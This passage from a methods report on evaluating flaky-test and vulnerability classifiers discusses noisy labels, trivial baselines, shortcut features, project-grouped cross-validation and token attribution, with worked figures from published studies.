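| CodeBERT (125 million parameters) | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

On PrimeVul's test set, the models trained on BigVul had a lower F1 than the 0.05 they would have got by calling every function vulnerable. StarCoder2 still had an accuracy of 97% in the same test, because almost none of the functions are vulnerable.

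Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul than in BigVul. This alone lowers F1, but it explains only a small part of the fall. If 5% of BigVul's functions are vulnerable, StarCoder2's published accuracy and F1 there imply that it caught about 82% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flagged 3% of the others. The same rates on PrimeVul would give an F1 of 0.56. The published results don't show how much better labels, fewer copies and the split by date each contributed to the fall.

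Ding and colleagues also measured how many vulnerable functions a model misses when it may wrongly flag at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. StarCoder2, trained on PrimeVul, missed 89.6%. The test set had 25,911 functions, 695 of them vulnerable, so the model found about 72 of the vulnerable ones and raised up to 126 false alarms.

### Baselines that barely look at the code

The simplest baseline gives every example the same label, like the rule that called every IDoFT test flaky. When a share p of the tests is flaky, its precision is p and its recall is 1, so

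F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

This gives 0.06 when 3% of tests are flaky. For the widely used version of IDoFT, it gives 0.92 instead of the 0.91 mentioned earlier, because the label column marks 3,226 tests as flaky rather than the published 3,195.

In *Can We Classify Flaky Tests Using Only Test Code?*, Berndt, Kessel and colleagues (2026) used this baseline in an audit of FlakyXBert, a detector by More and Bradbury (2025). More and Bradbury had trained a separate model for each project in IDoFT and published an average weighted F1 of 0.95. The auditors found in the saved results that four of the twelve projects had a weighted F1 above 0.90 even though their models had not recognized any non-flaky tests.

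A classifier can get a high weighted F1 on an imbalanced project by giving every test the same label. If 19 of a project's 20 tests are flaky, labelling all 20 as flaky gives an F1 of 0.974 for the flaky class and 0 for the non-flaky class. The weighted average is 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0 ≈ 0.93.

Gültekin and colleagues later corrected one of the four cases. The file for fastjson contained the saved output of another project, admiral, and a rerun on fastjson's own data scored only 0.55. The other three projects scored between 0.91 and 0.95, no better than labeling every test flaky, which scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Three more files held another project's output. When all twelve projects were rerun on the right data, the average score fell to 0.83, compared with 0.66 for labeling every test flaky.

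FlakyXBert therefore does beat the constant rule on average. Two projects show how it could do so without recognizing flakiness. In junit-quickcheck and spring-data-r2dbc, Berndt and colleagues found that almost all the non-flaky tests contain the same piece of repair code. A test in junit-quickcheck ends like this after its repair:

```java
    // ... earlier assertions ...
    Enums.iterations = 0;   // only in the repaired version
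}
```

The test checks a shared counter that other code can change, and the new line resets it. A rule that looks only for this line has an F1 of 0.96 in that project, compared with the 0.94 that More and Bradbury published for a neural network.

Such giveaways result from how researchers built this version of IDoFT. Its non-flaky examples are formerly flaky tests that developers repaired. Each repaired test differs from its flaky original only in the repair, so a classifier trained on these pairs learns to recognize repairs. But most stable tests never needed a repair. For example, a rule that calls a test flaky unless it resets the counter `Enums.iterations` would raise 1,000 false alarms in a codebase with 1,000 stable tests that don't use that counter.

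Some repairs do contain general information about flakiness. In 77 of the 587 repaired tests, the developer changed a data structure, for instance from `HashMap`, which doesn't guarantee the order of its contents, to `LinkedHashMap`, which keeps them in insertion order. But most tests without `LinkedHashMap` don't need it, and a training set of repaired pairs contains few such tests.

Gültekin and colleagues replaced the repaired tests with ones that had given the same result in 500 runs. This removes the giveaway and changes the baseline. Only 2.4% of tests in the new data set are flaky, so a classifier that labels every test flaky gets an F1 of about 0.05.

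Preprocessing can also create a shortcut. Flakify keeps only the statements in a test that match a list of known warning signs, so a test without any becomes an empty method. In the project adyen-java-api-library, after Gültekin and colleagues repaired some damaged rows, 32 of the 35 non-flaky training examples were empty, while none of the 36 flaky ones were. A rule that calls every non-empty test flaky would have an F1 of 0.96 on those examples. FlakyXBert's score on the project rose from 0.31 to 0.94 with the repaired rows, which would look like an improvement to anyone who hadn't tried this rule.

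Besides the project-name rule from the worked case, it makes sense to try rules based on length and on single tokens. A short program can compute the MCC of the rule "contains this token" for every token in the training data, then apply the best few rules to the test data.

A classifier trained on word counts is a stronger baseline. Risse and colleagues trained one in about half an hour on a laptop, using a standard method that combines many small decision trees. The third column below was calculated for this report from the share of functions labelled vulnerable, and the F1 scores to its right come from Risse and colleagues.

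| Data set | Labelled vulnerable | F1, flag everything | F1, word counts | F1, best published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 |

Risse and colleagues conclude from BigVul and Devign that a classifier can score highly on these data sets without detecting vulnerabilities. BigVul supports this well, since an F1 of 0.86 is far above both the F1 of flagging everything and the 0.56 that a perfect detector could reach with its labels. Devign is weaker evidence. Word counts contain some information about its labels, since they gave 63% accuracy and always guessing "harmless" would give 52%. But their F1 of 0.62 is below that of flagging everything, and even the best published result is only slightly better than flagging everything. On DiverseVul, word counts hardly beat this baseline.

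A classifier that uses only word counts can score well without relying on a shortcut, since the name of a risky function may be good evidence of a flaw. But a more complicated model has to beat that score before anyone can credit it with using the structure of the code.

### Whether the text can settle the label

Even correct labels may depend on information that the classifier never receives. Risse and colleagues confirmed by hand that 151 functions were vulnerable. The two researchers who did the check judged that none of the flaws could be identified from the function alone.

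One example comes from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. A function divides a size by the parameter `num_splits` and crashes if the parameter is zero. The code that calls the function may already reject zero, so the function alone doesn't show whether the crash can happen. Most of the 151 cases depended on an argument like this one or on the behaviour of another function.

The researchers also took 90 functions labelled harmless and tried to invent surrounding code that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded for 82. A reader who sees only the function therefore can't be certain that either label is correct.

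A classifier only needs to estimate how likely a flaw is, so certainty is a high standard for it. A missing check for zero makes a flaw more likely, even if callers sometimes perform the check themselves. Inventing a harmful context for a harmless function shows that such a context is possible, but not that it is common. The study doesn't rule out a useful warning tool, though it makes near-perfect scores on isolated functions hard to believe.

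In a study by Berndt and colleagues, two reviewers read 50 flaky tests from IDoFT and rated how likely a skilled Java developer would be to classify each as flaky, from 1 (very likely) to 5 (very unlikely). They spent at most five minutes on each test. Their average ratings were 3.08 and 3.14, near the middle of the scale. Their agreement, measured by a weighted kappa, was 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

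The ratings were more divided than the averages suggest. Out of 100 ratings, the reviewers chose "likely" 36 times and "very unlikely" 24 times, but the middle rating only 8 times. Tests that developers had repaired by changing an assertion had an average rating of 2.2. One of these compared two JSON strings, and JSON doesn't guarantee the order of fields, so the problem was visible in the test. Tests that needed a variable reset averaged 3.9. The reviewers thought a developer would be unlikely to spot the `Enums.iterations` problem because the code that changes the counter is elsewhere.

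These ratings probably make the task look easier than it is. All 50 tests were flaky, so the reviewers never had to tell flaky tests from stable ones, and they could look up the repair when the problem wasn't obvious. A better check for a new data set mixes flaky and stable tests, hides the labels and repairs from the reviewers, and compares their verdicts with the labels.

Results from elsewhere also depend on the kind of flakiness. Gültekin and colleagues collected 86 flaky tests that operate whole web applications. Even with both the test's code and its run logs, they could identify a cause for only 42% of them. One test, which waited for price data from a live service, failed 44 times and passed 3 times on the same version. On FlakeBench, by contrast, a CodeBERT classifier found 261 of 263 flaky tests in projects it had not trained on. Those flaky tests came from a collection that included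 a test only if its curators could recognize the cause from the repair, which favours causes visible in the code.

### What each check costs

The costs below come from the studies above where available, and the rest are estimates. The stopping points are rules of thumb. Stopping means repairing the data, or changing what the classifier predicts or is allowed to read, before spending more time on training.

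| Check | Cost | Result that should stop the work |
|---|---|---|
| Search for near-duplicates | 5 hours for 112,000 files on a 16-core machine | More than a few per cent of test examples have a copy in the training data, or copies have opposite labels |
| Run the experiment with shuffled labels | One extra run | MCC clearly above 0 |
| Read 50 positive labels | About 25 hours for vulnerabilities, at half an hour each | So many labels are wrong that a perfect detector would score below the published classifiers |
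| Give every example the same label | Minutes | The classifier's F1 is no higher |
| Try rules based on project, length or a single token | An hour or two | One rule comes close to the classifier's MCC |
| Train on word counts | Half an hour on a laptop | A far larger model scores about the same |
| Have two people judge 50 mixed examples without seeing the labels | About 4 hours each, at five minutes per example | Their verdicts match the labels no better than chance |

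## Choosing a test set that stands in for a new codebase

After cleaning the data, the experimenter must decide which examples to hold back for testing. The test score is a fair estimate of performance only on future code that resembles the training data as closely as the test examples do.

| Split | What the two sides never share | Future use it stands in for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Individual examples | Labelling the rest of a codebase that someone has partly labelled |
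| By file or class | Files or test classes | New files in a known project |
| By date | Periods | Next month's code in known projects |
| By project | Projects | An unfamiliar codebase |
| By organisation | Companies or developer communities | A company with its own libraries and naming habits |
| By label source | Ways of finding the labels | A team that does its own reruns or security audits |

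Someone who downloads a trained classifier for a new codebase needs it to have been tested with at least a split by project. Related projects, such as Hadoop and Oozie in the worked case, should be on the same side of the split. Ideally, the training code is also older than the test code, and the test labels come from the method that the new team would use. A random split is right for other purposes, such as when a team has rerun 2,000 of its 10,000 tests and wants a guess about the other 8,000.

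### Random splits and splits by class

Medeiros and colleagues used random fivefold cross-validation on balanced data for their main experiment in Swift, and a random forest reached an F1 of 0.86 and an MCC of 0.75. Most of their flaky labels came from project histories. To check these labels, they repeated the experiment with only the 25 flaky tests that reruns had exposed. The F1 fell only slightly, to 0.84, which they took as a sign that the history labels are sound.

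However, 17 of those 25 tests come from one project, DuckDuckGo's browser for iOS, which supplies only 4.5% of the stable tests. On balanced data, a rule that flags every DuckDuckGo test would have a recall of 0.68, a precision of about 0.94, an F1 of 0.79 and an MCC of about 0.66. The forest's MCC is higher, at 0.76, but random folds can't show how much of that score comes from recognizing the project.

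Training a separate classifier for each project removes that clue, but a smaller version of the problem remains. Haben and colleagues collected 837 tests that developers of nine Python projects had marked with `@flaky`, an annotation that reruns a test after a failure. They deleted the annotation from the text, then trained and tested a forest on a random 80/20 split of each project's tests. The MCC averaged 0.80 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.99.

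Developers can also put the annotation on a class, which marks every test in it. Haben and colleagues found this in some projects, including jira and python-telegram-bot. The forest's MCC was 0.95 on jira and 0.99 on python-telegram-bot. Tests in one class usually share set-up code and names, so if eight of a class's ten tests are in the training data, the forest can classify the other two by recognizing the class. The researchers defend the annotations on the grounds that these classes test user interfaces, a common source of flakiness. That makes the labels more believable, but it doesn't make the split harder. Keeping all of a class's tests on the same side of the split would show how well the forest does on a new class.

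Leaving out these two projects lowers the average MCC only to 0.76, though whole-class marking may affect others among the nine. Haben and colleagues also reran python-telegram-bot's tests 300 times and found 20 that both passed and failed. A forest trained on the project's other tests flagged none of 20 unmarked tests chosen for comparison and all 20 tests with mixed results, including two that the developers hadn't marked. Those two are the best evidence here that the forest learned more than the developers' marks, but they are a small sample from a project whose other tests were in the training data.

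Haben and colleagues conclude that vocabulary-based models "can be generalised to other projects and programming languages". Their results support this for the training method, since someone can collect labels in a Python project and train a useful model there. But they tested every Python model only on the project that supplied its training data, so the results don't show that a trained model works on another project.

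### Grouped cross-validation

In grouped cross-validation by project, the experimenter keeps each project whole when dividing the data into parts, or folds. Every project then serves as an unfamiliar codebase exactly once. With the Python library scikit-learn, the core of it is short:

```python
splitter = StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5, shuffle=True, random_state=0)

for train, test in splitter.split(code, labels, groups=projects):
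    model = make_pipeline(TfidfVectorizer(), LogisticRegression())
    model.fit(code[train], labels[train])
    scores[test] = model.predict_proba(code[test])[:, 1]
```

The pipeline is inside the loop so that each round builds both its vocabulary and its model from the training projects alone. Selecting tokens by information gain also has to happen inside the loop, as does choosing the threshold, the number of training rounds and other settings. Choosing these settings requires a third group of projects. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of data sets whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, also uses a third group for this purpose. Its validation data come from different sources than the training and test data, and differ from the training data in the same kind of way as the test data do.

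"Stratified" in the code means that the splitter tries to give each fold a similar share of flaky tests. Without this, a fold can end up with almost none. In the Swift data, a fold containing ios-oss, Maccy and swift-snapshot-testing would have five flaky tests, so a single test would change recall by 20 percentage points. *NeuroFlake* (2026) describes a version for data with several kinds of flakiness, which labels each project by the most critical kind found there and then spreads these labels across the folds. For example, a project with 120 stable tests and five concurrency problems counts as a concurrency project.

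Some classifiers can't be tested this way. FlakyXBert needs labelled examples from the project it will be used on, so its scores always measure performance within a known project.

Gültekin and colleagues provide the clearest comparison between the two kinds of cross-validation. They used the data set that they had built with stable tests from 500 reruns, which has 54,468 tests from 57 projects. They trained two CodeBERT classifiers that differ mainly in the loss function, and scored each under both procedures:

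| Split of the same data | F1, first classifier | F1, second classifier | F1, flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, ten folds | 0.746 | 0.686 | 0.047 |
| By project, four folds | 0.035 | 0.070 | 0.054 |

The tests and labels are the same in both rows, so neither can explain the fall from 0.746 to 0.035. The amount of training data differs a little, because ten folds leave about 90% of the data for training and four leave about 75%, but this can hardly explain so large a fall. The first classifier's weighted F1 fell only from 0.989 to 0.958.

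Keeping training and test projects separate doesn't always lower the score. On FlakeBench, CodeBERT found nearly every flaky test in unfamiliar projects and had an F1 of 0.984. Gültekin and colleagues point out that 63% of FlakeBench's projects contribute exactly one flaky test, while the median in their own data is 13. A classifier gains little from recognizing a project with one flaky test, so its success on FlakeBench has to come from words or patterns that several projects share.

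### Why the number of projects limits certainty

Tests from the same project resemble each other, so a classifier tends to get many of them right or many of them wrong together. A thousand test examples from five projects therefore reveal much less about a sixth project than a thousand examples from a thousand projects would. Survey statisticians use a formula for this situation. With n examples, m of them from each project, the effective number of independent examples is

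n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between results within a project, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are all alike.

Gültekin and colleagues' data contain 1,319 flaky tests from 57 projects, or about 23 per project. If the within-project correlation ρ is 0.3, the effective number of independent tests is 1,319 / (1 + 22 × 0.3), or about 173. If the classifier's recall were 0.50, the usual 95% margin would be about ±0.075, compared with ±0.027 for 1,319 independent tests. Ten times as many flaky tests from the same 57 projects would raise the effective number only to about 188, and no number of tests could raise it above 57 / 0.3 = 190. Ten times as many projects would raise it to about 1,730. Projects of unequal size reduce the effective number further, because a few large ones dominate the sample.

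The published spread between folds is a similar reason for caution. The first classifier's F1 of 0.035 has a standard deviation of 0.058 over four folds. Since F1 can't be negative, one fold must have scored above 0.1 and the others close to zero. Four such folds are enough to rule out an F1 near 0.746, but not to determine whether the classifier is better or worse than flagging everything, or which of the two classifiers is better.

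A more direct way to estimate the uncertainty is to resample projects. After cross-validation, a program draws at random from the 57 projects 57 times, with repeats allowed, computes the score on the drawn projects' tests, and does this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the scores is a reasonable interval. Resampling individual tests would give an interval that is far too narrow.

Averaging the score over projects, so that each counts equally, stops one large project from deciding the result, but the baseline must then be averaged the same way. On FlakeFlagger, the corrected version of Flakify had an average F1 per project of 0.07 when tested on projects not used in training. Flagging every test also gives an F1 of 0.07 on the pooled data, where 3.7% of the tests are flaky. Averaged over projects, however, flagging every test gives 0.14, twice Flakify's score. This average is higher than the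 pooled score because some projects have a much higher share of flaky tests.

### Later code from the same projects

A classifier that runs inside one project only has to classify new code from that project. To test this case, Haben and colleagues trained a separate random forest on each of six Java projects from the DeFlaker data. They put the earliest 80% of each project's flaky tests in the training data and the latest 20% in the test data, then compared the result with that of a random split.

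The later tests were harder to classify in most projects. Performance fell by 7% on average, and most in OkHttp, where the MCC went from 0.39 to 0.18. It also fell in Achilles, HBase and Togglz. It rose by 10 points in Oozie and 13 in Oryx. But Oozie's test data had only nine stable tests, and most of Oryx's flaky tests came from a single version, so sorting them by date changed little.

For OkHttp, an MCC of 0.18 makes it hard to accept Haben and colleagues' conclusion that the method can still predict flaky tests decently. A classifier would get that score if it caught 6 of 20 flaky tests and wrongly flagged 22 of 236 stable ones. The average is also uncertain, because Togglz has only 20 flaky tests in total, which leaves four for testing, and Oryx has about eight.

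Two features of the design probably make the task easier than it would be in real use. The flaky tests span only five weeks in HBase and less than two months in Oryx, so the test data is only slightly later than the training data. The stable tests come from two versions of the same project, so a test that exists in both versions can appear in both the training data and the test data. The forest can classify that test correctly by memorizing it, without learning anything about stability.

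When the data come from many projects, a split by date also leaves most projects in both the training and test sets, so a token like "orion" would still predict flakiness. A date split is useful for estimating performance on an unfamiliar codebase only when combined with a split by project.

### New projects with new labels

Camara and colleagues trained eight kinds of classifier on the data from the original vocabulary study and then applied them to flaky tests from iDFlakies, a collection that other researchers had built by rerunning tests in different orders. One group of 80 tests came from projects in the training data, and another group of 256 came from other projects. These are the results for four of the classifiers:

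| Classifier | Recall, original held-out tests | Recall, same projects with new labels | Recall, other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Support vector machine | 0.86 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.48 |

The forest, which had the best overall scores on the original data, found 6 of the 80 flaky tests and 4 of the 256. Camara and colleagues conclude that the vocabulary from the original study can't be used directly elsewhere. They suggest overfitting as a possible reason, since there were many tokens and few examples.

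They could measure only recall, because iDFlakies contains no stable tests. A classifier that flags every test would have a recall of 1 here. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates two groups with a weighted sum of the features, therefore isn't necessarily the best of the four, because it may flag more of both flaky and stable tests.

In the original results, the forest had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.89 on balanced data, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 2% of the stable tests. It flagged flaky tests from other projects at a similar rate, 1.6%. By the same estimate, linear discriminant analysis wrongly flagged 16% of the stable tests, and it flagged 48% of the flaky tests from other projects. It may have learned something that helps on new projects, or it may flag half of all unfamiliar tests. Running it on stable tests from the same 64 projects would show which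 explanation is right.

New project names can't fully explain the low recall, because the forest did almost as badly on the projects it had trained on. The kind of flakiness also changed. About half of the 256 tests are order-dependent, meaning they pass or fail depending on which tests ran before them. The cause is often in another test or in shared set-up code, which isn't part of these classifiers' input. So the experiment splits the data by label source as much as by project, and it probably understates how well the classifiers would find the kinds of flakiness they were trained on.

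A study of SAP HANA, a large database product, shows how the source of labels affects scores within one project. Berndt and colleagues, in work first published in 2023, compared two sets of labels. One came from a dedicated experiment that ran tests 100 times on a single version of the product. The other came from everyday testing throughout 2021, in which the system reran each failed test three times and labeled it flaky if the results were mixed. With random fivefold cross-validation on balanced data, a random forest had an F1 of 0.92 on the experiment and 0.75 on the everyday data. CodeBERT, tested on a single random split, scored 0.99 and 0.82.

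Berndt and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. The everyday data cover a year of changing code, and their labels contain more noise, because a failure elsewhere in the system can make a reliable test look flaky. In July 2021, such failures affected about 10% of builds. The researchers tried to exclude the affected builds by keeping only those in which more than 99% of tests passed.

The two methods also found mostly different flaky tests, with only 121 in common between the 652 from the experiment and the 1,137 from the everyday data. Nobody trained a classifier on one set and tested it on the other, so the fall from 0.92 to 0.75 doesn't measure transfer. With so little overlap, a transfer test might well have given a lower score. SAP didn't deploy the models, partly because the team expected accuracy to decay as the code changed. The team also saw little use in warning developers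 about words like "virtual" when the tests have to cover the feature the word refers to.

### From FFmpeg to QEMU

The vulnerability dataset Devign allows a similar comparison because its functions come from two C projects, FFmpeg (video processing) and QEMU (computer emulation). In *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features*, Chiu (2026) trained a logistic regression on single tokens, pairs of neighbouring tokens and five simple measures such as line count. Chiu trained and tested one version on a random split of both projects, and trained another on FFmpeg and tested it on QEMU.

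| | Random split | FFmpeg to QEMU |
|---|---|---|
| Training functions | 21,854 | 9,769 |
| Test functions | 2,732 | 17,549 |
| Base rate in the test data | 0.456 | 0.426 |
| PR-AUC | 0.642 | 0.436 |
| Recall in the top tenth | 0.161 | 0.105 |
| F1 | 0.619 | 0.398 |
| F1, flag everything | 0.626 | 0.598 |

The PR-AUC on QEMU (0.436) is about two thirds of the PR-AUC on the random split (0.642), but that ratio overstates the QEMU result because a random ranking already scores 0.426 there. On the random split, the classifier covered about a third of the distance from a random ranking to a perfect one: (0.642 − 0.456) / (1 − 0.456) = 0.34. On QEMU, it covered only 2%: (0.436 − 0.426) / (1 − 0.426) = 0.02. With single tokens alone, the PR-AUC on QEMU was 0.423, slightly below the base rate of 0.426.

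Recall in the top tenth is the share of all vulnerable functions that a reviewer would find by reading the 10% with the highest scores. A random order gives 0.10. A perfect order would give only 0.22 on the random split and 0.23 on QEMU, because almost half the functions are vulnerable and they don't fit in a tenth of the list. In the random split, the top 273 functions include about 201 vulnerable ones, or 73%. In QEMU, the top 1,755 include about 785, or 45%, compared with 43% for functions picked at random.

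The F1 scores are less useful because they depend on the threshold. On both test sets, the classifier scored a lower F1 than flagging everything would, even where its ranking was clearly better than chance.

The classifier's good result on the random split can't be explained by its recognizing which project a function came from. In FFmpeg, 51% of functions are labelled as flawed, and in QEMU 43% are, so ranking every FFmpeg function above every QEMU function would give a PR-AUC of only about 0.49. The classifier must have used differences between functions within each project. It could have relied on near-copies of training functions, names from a component with many labelled flaws, or real signs of a flaw that look different in the other project.

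The cross-project version also had less than half as much training data, which may account for part of the fall. Training on a random 9,769 functions from both projects would show how much of the fall is due to the smaller training set. The result also comes from only one pair of projects, tested in one direction. By the reasoning about effective numbers, the 17,549 functions from QEMU are weak evidence about any third project, even though they are good evidence about QEMU.

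### Vulnerabilities disclosed after training

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, used a test set that differed from the training data in both date and label source. They collected 200 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and the Chromium browser, all disclosed on or after 1 May 2025, and checked each one and its fix by hand. Their test set, VentiVul, contains all 13,326 functions they could extract from the affected files, and 263 of these functions (2%) are vulnerable. They trained detectors on four older data sets, tested each detector on all four, and then tested two kinds of detector on VentiVul.

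These are the F1 scores of LineVul, a detector based on CodeBERT. Juliet consists of artificial examples, while ICVul, like BigVul, comes from security fixes. The last row is calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each data set.

| Trained on | Juliet | Devign | BigVul | ICVul | VentiVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.04 |
| Devign | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 0.04 |
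| BigVul | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| ICVul | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.04 |
| Flag everything | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

On data sets other than the one it was trained on, LineVul never scored more than about 0.03 above a baseline that flags everything, so even its scores above 0.50 there mean little.

Vulnerable functions are rarer in VentiVul than in BigVul, but that explains very little of the fall in LineVul's F1 from 0.91 to 0.07. With the same recall and false alarm rate as on BigVul, LineVul would still have an F1 of about 0.89 at a base rate of 2%.

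On VentiVul, LineVul trained on BigVul flagged at least one function for 76% of the Chromium vulnerabilities and for none of the Linux ones, so its predictions depended heavily on the project. It flagged 92 of the 263 vulnerable functions. VentiVul also contains the repaired version of each function, and LineVul flagged that version too in 86 of the 92 cases. It had apparently learned something about which functions tend to need security repairs, but hardly anything about the flaws themselves.

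VentiVul separates the training and test data by date, not by project, so older code from Chromium or Linux may be in the training data. A codebase that is both newer and from a different project could be even harder. However, some functions labeled harmless in VentiVul may have flaws that nobody had reported yet, which would make a good detector look worse than it is.

### What a drop does not tell you

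Lu and Lagaisse acknowledge that their data sets differ in labels, base rate, size and projects, so they can't say which difference caused the falls. Most of the comparisons above have the same problem to some extent. A lower score on new projects may mean that the classifier relied on a shortcut or that the new projects are harder.

*WILDS* gives the example of a program that counts heads of wheat in photographs. It may do worse on fields in another region because the plants there grow closer together, in which case it would do worse even if all its training photographs came from that region. The usual comparison, between new data and held-out data from the training sources, doesn't separate the difficulty of the new data from the effect of its unfamiliarity.

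The recommended solution is to keep the test data fixed and change only the training data. In Chiu's experiment, this would mean setting aside half of QEMU for testing, then training two classifiers of equal size, one on 9,769 functions from FFmpeg and the other on about 4,900 from each project. If the FFmpeg classifier has a PR-AUC of 0.44 on the QEMU test functions and the mixed one has 0.60, the difference comes from training on QEMU. If both have 0.44, QEMU is hard for this kind of classifier, or its labels are poor, and the fall from 0.642 is weak evidence of shortcuts.

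With enough projects, it is simpler to compare a model's accuracy on repositories it trained on with its accuracy on new ones. In the code completion task in *WILDS*, a model predicts the next token of a Python file. It predicted method and class names with 75.4% accuracy in repositories it had trained on and 67.9% in new ones. Because the data come from many repositories divided at random, the two groups should be about equally hard, so the 7.5-point gap is mostly due to unfamiliar code. The gap is not typical, because *WILDS* includes only data sets with a substantial drop in performance.

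Other checks can narrow down the cause of a fall:

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Unfamiliar vocabulary | Count the share of tokens in each test project that never occur in the training data, and see whether scores fall as it rises |
| Different base rate | Recompute precision and F1 with the old recall and false alarm rate at the new base rate |
| Worse labels | Have the same people read a sample of labels from both sets, using the same written rules |
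| Harder examples | Add some of the target project to the training data and keep the test data fixed |
| Less training data | Cut the random split's training data to the same size |

Even a drop in score that remains after all these checks has two possible explanations. Suppose adding QEMU functions to the training data raises the score on QEMU. The classifier may have learned which components attract security repairs, or it may have learned that a particular QEMU function is dangerous to call without checking its result. Both are specific to QEMU and are lost when the project is held out of training, but a QEMU developer would want a warning based on the second.

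## Finding out which words the classifier relies on

Researchers can use three procedures to examine the classifier's features more directly, because a lower score on new projects doesn't show which ones it was using. Attribution assigns each token a share of the prediction. Renaming changes the names in the test code and measures the effect on the score. Reduction deletes code for as long as the prediction stays the same.

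| Procedure | Access to the classifier | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Its weights | Listing suspicious tokens across thousands of examples |
| Renaming | Its outputs | Measuring how much a score depends on a chosen group of names |
| Reduction | Its outputs, several hundred times per example | Finding a small piece of code that is enough for one prediction |

### Dividing a prediction among the tokens

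Attribution is simple for a classifier that adds up weighted tokens, such as logistic regression, because each token contributes its weight times its value in the bag of words. Suppose a classifier starts from −3, adds 4 if a test contains "orion" and 1 if it contains "sleep", and converts the total into a probability with the logistic function. An empty test has a total of −3 and a probability of 0.05. A test with both words has a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88, and "orion" contributed four times as much to that total as "sleep".

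In a neural network, the nearest equivalent to a single weight for each token is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input number changes slightly. But the gradient shrinks as the output approaches 0 or 1. In the example, the gradient of the probability at the full test is 0.42 for "orion" and 0.10 for "sleep". These add up to 0.52, although the two words together raised the probability by 0.83.

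Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The method starts from a baseline, an input meant to contain no information, and moves to the real input in a straight line. It averages a feature's gradient along the way, then multiplies the average by the distance that the feature moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

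Here F is the classifier's output, x is the input, x′ is the baseline, and α is the fraction of the path covered. In the example, the baseline is the empty test, and the method attributes four fifths of the 0.83 increase to "orion" and one fifth to "sleep".

With the exact integral, the attributions add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Programs approximate the integral by averaging over a fixed number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference, and they recommend checking the sum every time.

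Credit can be divided in more than one reasonable way and still add up to the correct sum. Suppose the output is the smaller of two numbers, the input is 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0 and 0. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first number. A method that averages over the orders in which the two numbers could change gives half the credit to each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that the proofs singling out integrated gradients fix the path and the class of methods in advance.

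### What attribution found in CodeBERT

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Project-Specific Bias in Neural Code Models*, used integrated gradients to investigate why CodeBERT does worse on unfamiliar projects. They collected 1,000 GitHub projects by searching commit messages for keywords related to vulnerabilities, and balanced the vulnerable and harmless examples. They randomly split the code from 700 projects, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They used another 100 projects for validation and the remaining 200 for testing on unseen projects.

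Over five runs, CodeBERT averaged 81.66% accuracy within the 700 projects and 64.01% on the 200 new ones. Guessing gives about 50% on balanced data, so the classifier lost more than half of its advantage over guessing on the new projects. Near-copies on both sides of the random split may account for part of the difference.

Li and colleagues then computed attributions for the test examples from the 700 projects, using 50 steps and a baseline of zeros. CodeBERT represents each token as a list of numbers, so each token has a list of attributions. They added up the absolute values in each list to measure how strongly the token affected the output, but not in which direction.

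In one example, a function allocates memory with `malloc` and never frees it. Almost all the weight fell on names that the project's programmers had chosen, and hardly any on `malloc`. The token with the most weight was a project-defined name in 69.1% of test examples, and the top three tokens were all project-defined names in 48.1%.

The 48.1% needs to be compared with chance, because names are common in code. If 70% of the tokens in every function were project-defined names, three tokens picked at random would all be names 34% of the time. If 50% were, this would happen 12.5% of the time. "Project-defined" also covers every function, variable and macro name, including ones like `len` and `buffer` that thousands of projects define. The 48.1% therefore doesn't show how often CodeBERT relied on project-specific tokens.

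Li and colleagues also ranked the whole vocabulary by average attribution. Project-defined names made up 51.8% of the vocabulary but 86.9% of the top 1%. Rarity could explain some of this difference, because many project-defined names appear in only a few examples, and an average over few examples is more likely to be extreme.

### A score for project-specific words

To measure how project-specific a word is, Li and colleagues define a score called Cond-Idf, short for conditional inverse document frequency:

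Cond-Idf(w, l) = p(l | w) × log(N / n_w)

The first factor is the share of examples containing the word w that have the label l. In the second, N is the number of projects and n_w is the number that contain w. The score is high for a word that usually occurs with the label l and appears in few projects.

Pinto and colleagues published flaky-test counts for 25 projects, which can serve as an example. The token "coord" occurs in one project and only in flaky tests, so its score, using natural logarithms, is 1.00 × log(25 / 1) = 3.22. The token "id" occurs in 522 flaky and 52 non-flaky tests, so the first factor is 0.91. It appears in 9 to 13 projects, depending on how far the two published lists overlap, so its score is between 0.59 and 0.93.

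The score can be high for a word that doesn't help to predict the label. Suppose that, in a balanced data set, a product name occurs in one project and half of the tests containing it are flaky. Its score is 0.50 × 3.22 = 1.61, well above the score for "id". Subtracting the base rate from the first factor would fix this. The product name would then score 0, "coord" 1.61, and "id" between 0.27 and 0.42.

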